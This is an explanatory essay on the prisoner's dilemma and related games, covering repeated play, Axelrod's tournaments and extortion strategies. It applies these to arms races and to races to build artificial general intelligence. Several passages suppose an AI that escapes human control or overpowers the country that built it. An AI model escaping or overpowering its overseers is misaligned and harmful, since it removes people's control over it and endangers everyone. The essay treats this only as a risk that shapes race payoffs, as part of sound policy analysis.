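# Cooperation and the Prisoner's Dilemma in Technology Races and Global Risk

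## What is a prisoner's dilemma, and which games resemble it?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in the mathematical sense, meaning that what each party gets depends on the other's choice as well as its own. Two parties each choose whether to cooperate, by holding back for the common good, or to defect, by taking a private advantage. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, both end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

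Researchers have applied the game to arms races, public goods and many other subjects, as Roth (1993) recounts in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*. It has also become a common explanation for why rivals keep developing technologies that could harm everyone. For example, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that can each gain by speeding up work on AI able to replace human thinking at most tasks, but may both end up worse off as a result.

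In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties who each reason correctly about their own interest do worse than two who simply cooperate. This raises the questions of when rivals can both hold back, and whether a disposition to cooperate should rank above the gains from being smarter or knowing more. Both answers depend on which game the rivals are playing, and several games look much like a prisoner's dilemma from outside.

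### An experiment and a story

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, where mathematicians and other academics were studying military strategy after the Second World War. Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people would settle on what game theorists now call a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

In January 1950 Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds for pennies. Roth calculates that equilibrium play would have earned one player nothing and the other 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They earned 40 and 65 cents, well above the equilibrium but short of full cooperation. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the equilibrium as a prediction of behaviour, and Flood's *Some Experimental Games* (1958) proposed a "split-the-difference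 principle" to supplement the theory. Nash disagreed. He wrote to them that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game in which each can respond to the other's earlier moves, so the result is weak evidence about a single round. Repetition does change the analysis, and everything below concerns a single round.

Albert Tucker, who had been Nash's graduate adviser, added the prisoners a few months later in a handout explaining the game to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) lists the handout as "A Two-Person Dilemma", from May 1950. In the usual telling, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and can prove only a minor charge. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence on the minor charge. Cooperating here means staying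 silent, which serves the suspects' common good rather than the prosecutor's. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

### Why both defect

Suppose two rival states, A and B, can each build a new kind of weapon (defect) or forgo it (cooperate). A payoff matrix shows the four possible results, with A's payoff first in each cell and B's second. Higher numbers are better.

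| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 (R, R) | 0, 8 (S, T) |
| **A defects** | 8, 0 (T, S) | 3, 3 (P, P) |

T is the temptation to defect alone, because the only state with the weapon can dictate terms. R is the reward for joint cooperation, here a world without the weapon. P is the punishment for joint defection, where both states have paid for the weapon and live in more danger. S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma, so these numbers are only one example.

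If B forgoes the weapon, A gets 6 by forgoing it too and 8 by building it, so A should build. If B builds it, A gets 0 by forgoing it and 3 by building it, so A should again build. Game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other party does. B's payoffs mirror A's, so B builds as well, and each gets 3.

That result is an equilibrium, because a state that disarmed alone would fall from 3 to 0. It is also the only one. At joint cooperation either state could gain 2 by building in secret. Yet joint cooperation is better for both, in the plain sense that each state prefers 6 to 3. (Economists call a result "Pareto optimal" when no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off; joint defection fails that test.)

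The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, for the argument to work, each party has to know only its own payoffs, and the payoffs need not be selfish. Two governments that care only about their own citizens' safety can face the same dilemma. The parties need not be alike, as long as each ranks the four results in this order. In a single round only the order matters, but the sizes of the payoffs begin to matter once the parties meet again. For that case, many authors add the condition that R be at least the average of T and S. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every time.

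Some game theorists, among them Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, object to treating the game as a problem of cooperation. They argue that the problem has no solution if joint cooperation is not an equilibrium. They are right about a single round with fixed payoffs. A promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs, so a party that believed the promise would still gain by defecting. Enforcement can help by adding a penalty that changes the payoffs, but then the parties are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

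### Stag hunt: when fear is the only obstacle

Now suppose that each state wants the weapon only as insurance. Being the only owner then brings little besides expense, so T falls from 8 to 4, while the other payoffs stay the same.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game is called a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters who surround a stag will all eat well if everyone stays in place. If one runs off after a hare, that hunter eats a little and the rest go hungry. Each party wants to cooperate if the other cooperates, because R is now above T, and to defect if the other defects, because P is still above S. Joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria, and everyone prefers the first.

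Even so, the parties may fail to cooperate. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, A's expected payoff is 6p from cooperating and 4p + 3(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better only when p is above 0.6, so a state that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to hold back should still build the weapon.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, read the stag hunt as a model of disarmament. He took the four payoffs one at a time and examined what in geography, weapons and politics raises or lowers each. Thomas Schelling had already used small payoff matrices in 1960 to model the fear of a surprise attack. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, finds hardly any other game theory in the nuclear strategy of that period, despite a common belief that the strategists relied on it.

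The security dilemma is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping lanes could also raid other states' coasts and cut them off from their colonies, whatever the British intended. States that are all content with the status quo can therefore arm against one another because each sees the others' precautions as a threat.

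In a stag hunt, parties defect out of fear. In a prisoner's dilemma they also hope to gain, which changes how much verification (checking that others keep to an agreement) can help. A state in a stag hunt that can see its rival holding back has every reason to hold back too, so Jervis recommends inspection, along with splitting one large bargain into many small ones so that a single betrayal does little harm. A state in a prisoner's dilemma would build the weapon even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, because it would gain by doing so, and inspection therefore helps only if getting caught has bad consequences.

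### Chicken: when joint defection is the worst result

If the two states in the earlier prisoner's dilemma would probably fight a ruinous war once both had the weapon, P drops from 3 to −10, below S.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A defects** | 8, 0 | −10, −10 |

The game of chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to it in 1957, and Anatol Rapoport wrote it as a matrix in 1965, according to O'Neill. A nuclear crisis is the standard example. Each government wants the other to back down, but backing down is much better than going to war.

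Neither move dominates, because a driver does best to go straight if the other will swerve and to swerve if the other won't. The stable results are the two in which one driver swerves and the other wins. With these numbers, swerving is the better choice once the chance that the other driver will go straight exceeds one in six.

So the outcome depends on which side can convince the other that it will not or cannot swerve. Jervis lists some tactics for this, including feigning irrationality and pretending not to understand the situation. If both sides commit to standing firm, they crash. It is safer for both to commit to yielding, or to accept a rule beforehand about who gives way.

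Making the shared disaster worse removes the certainty of joint defection, but it does not necessarily make restraint easier, because it also gives leverage to whoever seems more willing to risk the disaster. Jervis notes that the same thing happens when everyone values cooperation highly. De Gaulle, for example, got his way by threatening to break up the Common Market, because his partners could not bear to lose it.

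### Deadlock and harmony: when there is nothing to solve

In two other games, the parties' interests determine the outcome without any dilemma. In one, each state wants the weapon mainly to hold off a third country, and would rather both had it than neither. This raises P, the payoff when both have it, from 3 to 7, above R, the payoff when neither does.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
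| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A defects** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

This is deadlock. Defecting dominates, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but joint defection is now what both prefer to joint restraint, and no treaty could improve on it for either of them. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the case of a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer an arms race to arms control. Deadlock does not even require both to feel this way. If one party prefers joint defection, there is no shared gain for an agreement to capture. (People outside the game may of course have good reason to regret the result.)

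Harmony is the opposite case. Suppose the two states are choosing whether to vaccinate their people against an epidemic disease. Vaccination protects the country that pays for it and also benefits its neighbour.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | 5, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 5 | 3, 3 |

Cooperating dominates here because it gives a state a higher payoff whatever the other does (6 rather than 4, or 5 rather than 3). Each state cooperates out of self-interest, so neither needs a treaty. Oye's example is free trade as its firmest believers see it, where a country gains by opening its markets even if every other country keeps its own closed.

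### Changing the game

The five games differ only in how they rank the same four results.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Stable result | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both defect | Enforcement |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Both cooperate, or both defect | Assurance |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One yields | Commitment |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both defect | Nothing, while preferences stay as they are |
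| Harmony | R > S > T > P | Both cooperate | Nothing needed |

Changing one payoff can be enough to move the parties from one row to another, so policy can target the payoffs. Suppose the two states in the prisoner's dilemma sign a treaty that lowers a state's payoff by 4 if it builds the weapon while the other keeps its word. T then falls from 8 to 4, and the game becomes the stag hunt above. If allies also guarantee to compensate a cheated state for most of its loss, S rises from 0 to 5 and the game becomes harmony, with the same numbers as in the vaccination case. Bruns (2018), writing about the management of shared resources, describes the same route from the prisoner's dilemma through the stag hunt to a game without conflict, and notes that each dilemma along the way poses a different problem for whoever designs the rules.

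Someone has to impose the penalty and honour the guarantee, but states have no government above them to do either. Oye lists some steps they can take instead. A state can buy defensive weapons rather than offensive ones, which lowers its own gain from attacking and its rival's fear of being attacked. It can station troops on an ally's exposed border, so that breaking its promise to defend the ally would put those troops at risk. But a state that gives up the means of exploiting others often becomes easier to exploit.

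Payoffs also depend on what the parties believe. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed, in effect, about the size of S, the payoff for cooperating while the other side defects. Opponents of the programme thought the country had enough of a lead to survive a Soviet head start, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviet Union built the bomb first.

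This makes it hard to tell from states' behaviour which game they are playing. Two states that both arm may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in a stag hunt where each expected the other to arm, or in deadlock. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (Wagner, 1983) argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually poor models of international conflict, and that scholars had used them to blame the absence of a world government for quarrels that may owe more to aggressive intentions. Oye turned this warning into a rule of thumb: "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock". There is a failure of cooperation to explain only if the parties would prefer joint restraint.

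Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 that shows how easily the question can be overlooked. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, before Russia did. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. He had shown that P (both build) is better for Britain than S (only Russia builds), which is true in a stag hunt and in deadlock as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. He never mentioned the case in which neither side built.

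## When does repetition make cooperation stable?

Rivals usually meet more than once. A state that secretly builds a weapon gains this year, but its rival can respond next year, and the state may lose more from the end of cooperation than it gained by cheating. Two selfish parties can therefore cooperate without trusting or liking each other, as long as each expects the other to retaliate against cheating.

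The threat matters more when the parties are more likely to meet again. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance after each round that another will follow. If δ is 0.9, the game has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round and lasts ten rounds on average.

### How likely must another round be?

The harshest threat is the grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. Suppose B plays this way. If A always cooperates, A gets R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). If A defects at once, A gets T in the first round and P in every later one, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays at least as well when

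R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threat is credible, because once each expects the other to defect for ever, neither can do better than defect.

With T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12, payoffs that Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos used in an experiment on intelligence and cooperation, the threshold is 2/25, or 0.08. A player who cheats gains 2 now but loses 23 in every later round, so even an 8% chance of another round is enough to make cooperation stable. For the two states choosing whether to build a weapon, with payoffs of 8, 6, 3 and 0, the threshold is 0.4.

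Above the threshold, joint cooperation is an equilibrium but not the only one, so repetition makes cooperation possible without making it the expected result. If both parties always defect, neither gains by cooperating alone, however long the game lasts. More generally, the folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoffs the game can produce that give each player at least what it could secure for itself (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*).

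### When is cooperating the safer bet?

The grim trigger calculation assumes that A is sure of B's strategy. If A thinks B may instead defect in every round, A has to compare two risky choices. These are the expected totals for the whole game with the payoffs above and δ = 0.5.

| | B plays grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 96, 96 | 37, 75 |
| **A always defects** | 75, 37 | 50, 50 |

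This is a stag hunt. Repetition has removed the temptation to cheat a cooperative partner, but the fear of being the only cooperator remains. Here, A should play grim trigger if it thinks B is at least 38% likely to do the same. If δ were only 0.2, that threshold would be 78%.

Game theorists call a strategy risk dominant if it is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to do either thing. At even odds, grim trigger beats always defecting when R + (1 − δ)S ≥ (1 − δ)T + P, or

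δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

With the same payoffs, this threshold is 15/38, about 0.39, nearly five times the first. The sucker's payoff S now matters because A might receive it. For the two states with the weapon, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.625.

The stricter condition better predicts what people do. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money, mostly in repeated games that ended at random. In the first round of their seventh game, 14% of people cooperated when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49% did when it could. But when cooperation was an equilibrium without being the safer bet, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. When it was the safer bet, 56% cooperated in the seventh game and 63% in the fifteenth, though cooperation still stayed low in some experiments.

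Doubt about what the other player will do seems to explain much of the shortfall. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played against robots, with payoffs that made cooperation worthwhile once δ passed 0.5. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, a much stronger response than when people play each other. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *Coordination and Cooperation*, also found that people who take the risky, efficient option in a one-off stag hunt are more likely to cooperate in repeated games.

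Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, finds that when players can talk beforehand, a different threshold from the two above helps to predict cooperation.

### When everyone knows the last round

Suppose both parties know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100, both defect because there are no later rounds in which cooperation could be rewarded. Both can foresee this in round 99, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. When the number of rounds is known, players who reason this way and expect each other to do so will therefore defect in every round, as they would in a single-round game.

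People do not follow the argument to its conclusion. Flood and Dresher's two colleagues knew they had a hundred rounds and still cooperated much of the time. But in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005), people cooperated significantly more in games that ended at random than in games of a fixed length that lasted equally long on average. In games of fixed length, cooperation typically collapses near the end.

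### What happens after a mistake?

Players sometimes defect by accident or mistake cooperation for defection. Game theorists call these errors noise, and the best-known strategies differ greatly in how they recover from it.

| Strategy | Rule | After one mistake, if both play it |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect in every round | Both go on defecting |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever | Both defect for the rest of the game |
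| Tit for tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move | They take turns defecting until another mistake |
| Generous tit for tat | As tit for tat, but sometimes cooperate after a defection | They take turns defecting until one lets it pass |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeat the last move after T or R, switch after P or S | Both defect once, then cooperate again |

With the payoffs above, two tit-for-tat players in a feud average 31 each per round instead of 48. A second mistake may end the feud or lead to steady joint defection. In a long enough game, both players cooperate only a quarter of the time, even if mistakes are very rare.

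A generous player who forgives one defection in three ends such a feud after two retaliations on average. This need not invite exploitation, because an opponent who always defects against that player gets about 33 per round, well below 48. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers faster. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund reported that it was unexpectedly successful in evolutionary simulations. Its weakness is that it cooperates every second round against someone who always defects.

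The best remedy for noise depends on the other players. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod found that generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, and that contrition was even more effective against players who had. A contrite player accepts retaliation for its own mistake without defecting in return.

### Axelrod's tournaments

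Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. For the first, 14 researchers submitted programs, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and scored the most points. It averaged 504 points per match, compared with the 600 each player would have earned if both had always cooperated.

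Axelrod published an analysis and invited new entries. Tit for tat won again in the second tournament, which drew 62 entries and, like the first, included a random program. This time the entrants did not know how long the matches would last.

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to five traits. It is nice, meaning that it is never the first to defect. It is provocable, because it retaliates at once, and forgiving, because it returns to cooperation when the other player does. It is not envious, since it can never outscore its opponent in a match and won on total points instead. It is also simple enough for other players to understand.

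Later work has confirmed tit for tat's victories but supports a narrower conclusion. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) applied a different format to the scores from the first tournament. (The first author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.) It divided the 15 programs into three groups, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat won 11% of these contests, while the original runner-up won 30%. The eight nice programs together won 99.7%, so the success of nice programs as a group depended much less on the format than tit for tat's did.

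The same scores show signs of the known last round. The programs in second and sixth place each beat tit for tat by 600 points to 595, exactly the result of cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980 code running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more complex variant of tit for tat that could break cycles of retaliation, won 31%. The field suited both programs. Entries cooperated 75% of the time on average, probably because many entrants had read about tit for tat's first victory and designed their programs to cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues introduced errors into 1% of moves, tit for tat fell out of the top ten. Among 272 strategies playing without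 errors, most of the leaders had been trained with machine learning, and they profited partly by exploiting weaker opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well across all the conditions they tried.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a reciprocating player can also enforce unequal terms. In one of their examples, which uses Axelrod's payoffs, such a player, called an extortioner, cooperates with probability 11/13 after joint cooperation, 1/2 after being the only one to cooperate, 7/26 after defecting alone, and never after joint defection. Over a long game, the extortioner's gain above P is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent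 does. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns the opponent 1.91 per round and the extortioner 3.73. Tit for tat belongs to the same mathematical family, with the ratio of gains set to one.

An opponent who understands this can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve, though both players score lower in the meantime. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing works only if the extortioner is still watching and willing to change.

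Extortion does badly when successful strategies spread through a population, because extortioners who meet each other end up both defecting. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) reports simulations in which populations that began with extortion moved to generous strategies, which accept a lower score than a defecting opponent rather than punish it severely. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) likewise concludes that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution within one population, though it can help cooperation get started. Extortion fares better between two separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it.

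That exception may matter for a contest between two states, where there is no large population in which extortioners would die out. People do give in to extortion under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that an extortionate program earned more than a generous one when games were long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortioners averaged more than they would have earned from joint cooperation.

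### What carries over to a race that could end in catastrophe?

In a race for a dangerous technology, the last round may come without warning. This alone doesn't undermine cooperation, because the continuation probability already accounts for a random end. But the chance of another round may fall as the technology gets closer. If both sides can foresee when it will drop permanently below the threshold for cooperation, that date works like a known last round, and cooperation can unravel backwards from it. One side may also privately expect its next step to win the race, which gives it the incentives of a last round even if its rival expects many more.

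Winning matters because a decisive lead removes the rival's power to retaliate. Suppose that each round of hidden cheating brings a chance w of such a lead, after which the cheat collects T in every round. Suppose also that the rival discovers the cheating only after k rounds. The grim trigger condition then becomes

[δ(1 − w)]^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the two states with the weapon, the right-hand side is 0.4. If δ is 0.9 and a decisive lead is impossible, cooperation can survive a delay of up to eight rounds before discovery. With the same δ but w at 0.1, it can survive a delay of only four rounds. If one round of cheating is certain to be decisive, no continuation probability is high enough to sustain cooperation.

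A decisive lead may also make T much larger and S much worse. Rapoport and colleagues discuss a game with payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50, in which one defection can wipe out the gains from a long period of cooperation. The grim trigger threshold for this game is 0.96. They conjecture that tit for tat might not win a tournament if the two extreme payoffs were 200 and −200, which would raise the threshold to 0.99. Forgiveness is also riskier in such a game. Letting one apparent violation pass is sensible when the violation would do little harm, but not when it may have given the other side a permanent advantage.

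Retaliating in a race usually means racing too, which may raise the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. In the formula, this added danger makes cooperation easier to sustain, because it lowers P, which makes the punishment worse and the threshold lower. If P falls from 3 to 1, for example, the threshold for the two states falls from 0.4 to 0.29. But if P falls below S, the game becomes chicken. A cheated state would then rather stay behind than join the race, and a rival that knows this has little reason to fear the grim trigger.

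If cheating causes a catastrophe, nobody may be left to punish it. Fear of the disaster may still deter a government from cheating, because it would suffer too. But a government that thinks the danger is small will not have that fear, and the prospect of retaliation after the disaster cannot deter it instead.

Laboratory subjects also gain experience that rivals in a race may not. From their pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increases first-round cooperation by about 13 percentage points in people's first repeated game and by about 61 points in their fifteenth. People learned to respond to the likelihood of future rounds by playing many games, including some in which cooperation failed. Rivals cannot count on learning this way if their first failure could be a catastrophe.

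## Is a race for a dangerous technology a prisoner's dilemma?

The examples so far assumed what each state wanted. For a real technology the payoffs are uncertain, and writers on AI disagree about which game describes an AI race. A race is a prisoner's dilemma if each side would want to race even if the other held back, after counting the danger to itself. If the danger is great enough that each side would rather hold back when the other does, the race is a stag hunt. In either game, a side that expects its rival to race usually does best by racing too.

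People who see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma draw opposite conclusions from it. Critics of a pause say slowing down is futile. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argued that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven). But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats the competition as a tragic game whose only solution is global coordination.

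The usual reply is that winning is worth little if the technology destroys the winner. A nuclear weapon mainly endangers the country it is aimed at, whereas an AI that escaped human control would threaten its makers as much as their rivals. This risk could push T, the payoff for racing alone, below R, the payoff when both hold back.

### The prize for speed against a shared cost

Abraham and colleagues, at the RAND Corporation, built a model in which either game can arise. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the paper as AI that can replace human thinking at most tasks. The country that develops it receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. At equal pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins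 with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, each loses c because of the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

The expected payoffs are then:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting R from T gives (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. Here (0.5 − x) is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating, and (A − B) is what winning adds. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if their product, the gain from speed, exceeds c. If c is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the payoffs of a stag hunt.

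Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The gain from speed is 0.2 × 80, or 16.

| | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| T, accelerate alone | 66 | 51 |
| R, both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| P, both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| S, hold back alone | 34 | 19 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

A country that holds back always gives up the 16 points it could gain from speed, but it avoids the shared cost, c, only if its rival holds back too. It should therefore hold back when c multiplied by the probability that the rival holds back is more than 16. That probability must be above 64% if c is 25, and above 20% if c is 80. If c is 10, the country should not hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

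Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds. In each round there is a probability δ that AGI does not arrive, and the countries then collect an interim return on the AI they already have. Call this return r for each if both hold back, t for a country that accelerates alone, and u for each if both accelerate. If each country commits to one pace for the whole race, joint restraint is an equilibrium when

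(1 − δ)[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < δ(r − t).

With c = 10 and δ = 0.9, restraint holds if careful development earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. This advantage matters less as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds of interim returns remain.

Countries that can respond to each other do better. If both play grim trigger, the condition becomes

c + [δ/(1 − δ)](r − u) > (1 − δ)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + δ(t − u).

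If interim returns are the same at every pace, this reduces to c > (1 − δ)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With c = 10 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 10 and the right side is 1.6, so restraint is stable even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. A country that accelerates benefits only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, a one-in-ten chance. Otherwise, it starts a joint race and incurs the shared cost.

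If the rival takes k rounds to notice a defection, 1 − δ in the reduced condition becomes 1 − δ^k, and restraint can still be sustained with a delay of up to nine rounds. If the rival would never notice, the condition is the same as for a single round. These results somewhat overstate the prospects for cooperation, because in the model AGI is equally likely to arrive in each round however fast the countries go.

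### How likely must a disaster be?

In the RAND model, somebody always builds AGI, and going slowly avoids the harm to both sides. Some proposals instead call for not building a technology at all. Suppose each side gets 0 if neither builds it. If one side builds it and there is no disaster, the builder gets W and the other side gets L, a loss. With probability q, the technology causes a disaster and both sides get D, a large negative number. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first.

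When the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − q)W − q|D|, and holding back is worth 0. Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium once

q > W/(W + |D|).

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the chance of disaster must exceed 50%. This threshold falls to 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The loser's payoff L does not appear because a side cannot lose the race while its rival is holding back.

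Restraint is still risky above the threshold. If W = 10, L = −10 and D = −90, the threshold is 10%. Just above 10%, a side should hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival will. At q = 20%, the payoffs are R = 0, T = −10, P = −18 and S = −26, and a side needs to be 44% sure that its rival will hold back.

Fear of losing makes joint restraint harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". If losing the race is as bad as the disaster itself (L = −90), joint restraint is still an equilibrium, but the required confidence that the other side will hold back rises from 44% to 80% at q = 20%.

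### Why a worse disaster may not deter

In both models, once the rival is racing, the shared danger does not affect which choice is better. In the RAND model, a country whose rival accelerates loses c whether or not it accelerates too, so accelerating gains it 16 points even if c is 1,000. In the build-or-not model, a side whose rival builds faces the same chance of disaster whether or not it builds. At q = 20%, it gets −18 by building and −26 by holding back, so it should build. A government can therefore believe that the race is terrible for everyone and still be right that joining is the better response to a rival that is already racing.

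Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the moment when one side could deploy AGI. Suppose the winner takes the whole prize W, deployment costs I, and a disaster with payoff D occurs with probability q. The side that deploys first expects (1 − q)W − q|D| − I, while the side that waits expects −q|D|. Both face the same disaster term, so deploying first is better whenever W is above I/(1 − q), however large |D| is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when W is above (I + q|D|)/(1 − q). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where rational rivals deploy even though they expect a net loss.

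With I = 1, q = 20% and D = −90, the region covers prizes from 1.25 to 23.75. At a prize of 10, the side that deploys expects −11, but the side that waits expects −18. Doubling the size of the disaster raises the upper limit to 46.25 and leaves the lower limit unchanged, so a worse disaster widens the region without making either side more careful.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a government that does not strike first can expect to survive. Waiting brings no such safety in the AGI race, because Tan assumes that the rival will then deploy. Tan's conclusion depends largely on this assumption. If the rival might also wait, and both sides get 0 when neither deploys, then with the same numbers deploying is better only if the rival is more than 61% likely to deploy anyway. A worse disaster raises that threshold, so the size of the disaster again deters deployment once there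 is a real chance that the rival will wait.

Tan also argues that a leader has time to make its system safe if monitoring confirms that its rival is years from deployment. Near the end of the race, though, monitoring could frighten a laggard into deploying an unsafe system before the leader finishes.

A penalty that falls only on the side that deploys does not cancel out, so Tan proposes making developers deposit a large sum that they lose if they deploy without a safety certificate. No developer could deposit enough to match the losses from global ruin, but a smaller sum would still shrink the suicide region. Sharing the prize also helps. If the side that waits gets 45% of it, the region's lower limit rises from 1.25 to 12.5, so the two sides no longer rush to deploy for a prize of 10.

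The race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) also puts the risk on the racer. The unsafe move is always better within a single round, but it raises the chance that the winner suffers a setback. In an evolutionary model of this game, when the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, the most common strategy is to play unsafe in every round. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, it is to start safe and then copy.

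### Is winning alone worth it?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify racing are also reasons not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat even a nuclear power, and that states care above all about survival. If so, a rival that learned of the project would have reason to attack it, which could start a great-power war. An AI able to overpower the world's armies could also overpower the country that built it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people controlling it could end democracy at home.

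A country that races alone would face all of these dangers. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side would rather hold back if the other did, which makes the race a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They use the payoffs R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so, which fits their claim that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But they chose the payoffs to illustrate the game, and the required confidence would be much higher if T were close to R.

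If AI gives the winner a decisive military advantage, the prize is also larger. A government that expects to keep its project secret and its AI under control may still prefer to win alone. A leader who wants unchecked power may even see the end of democratic limits as a benefit.

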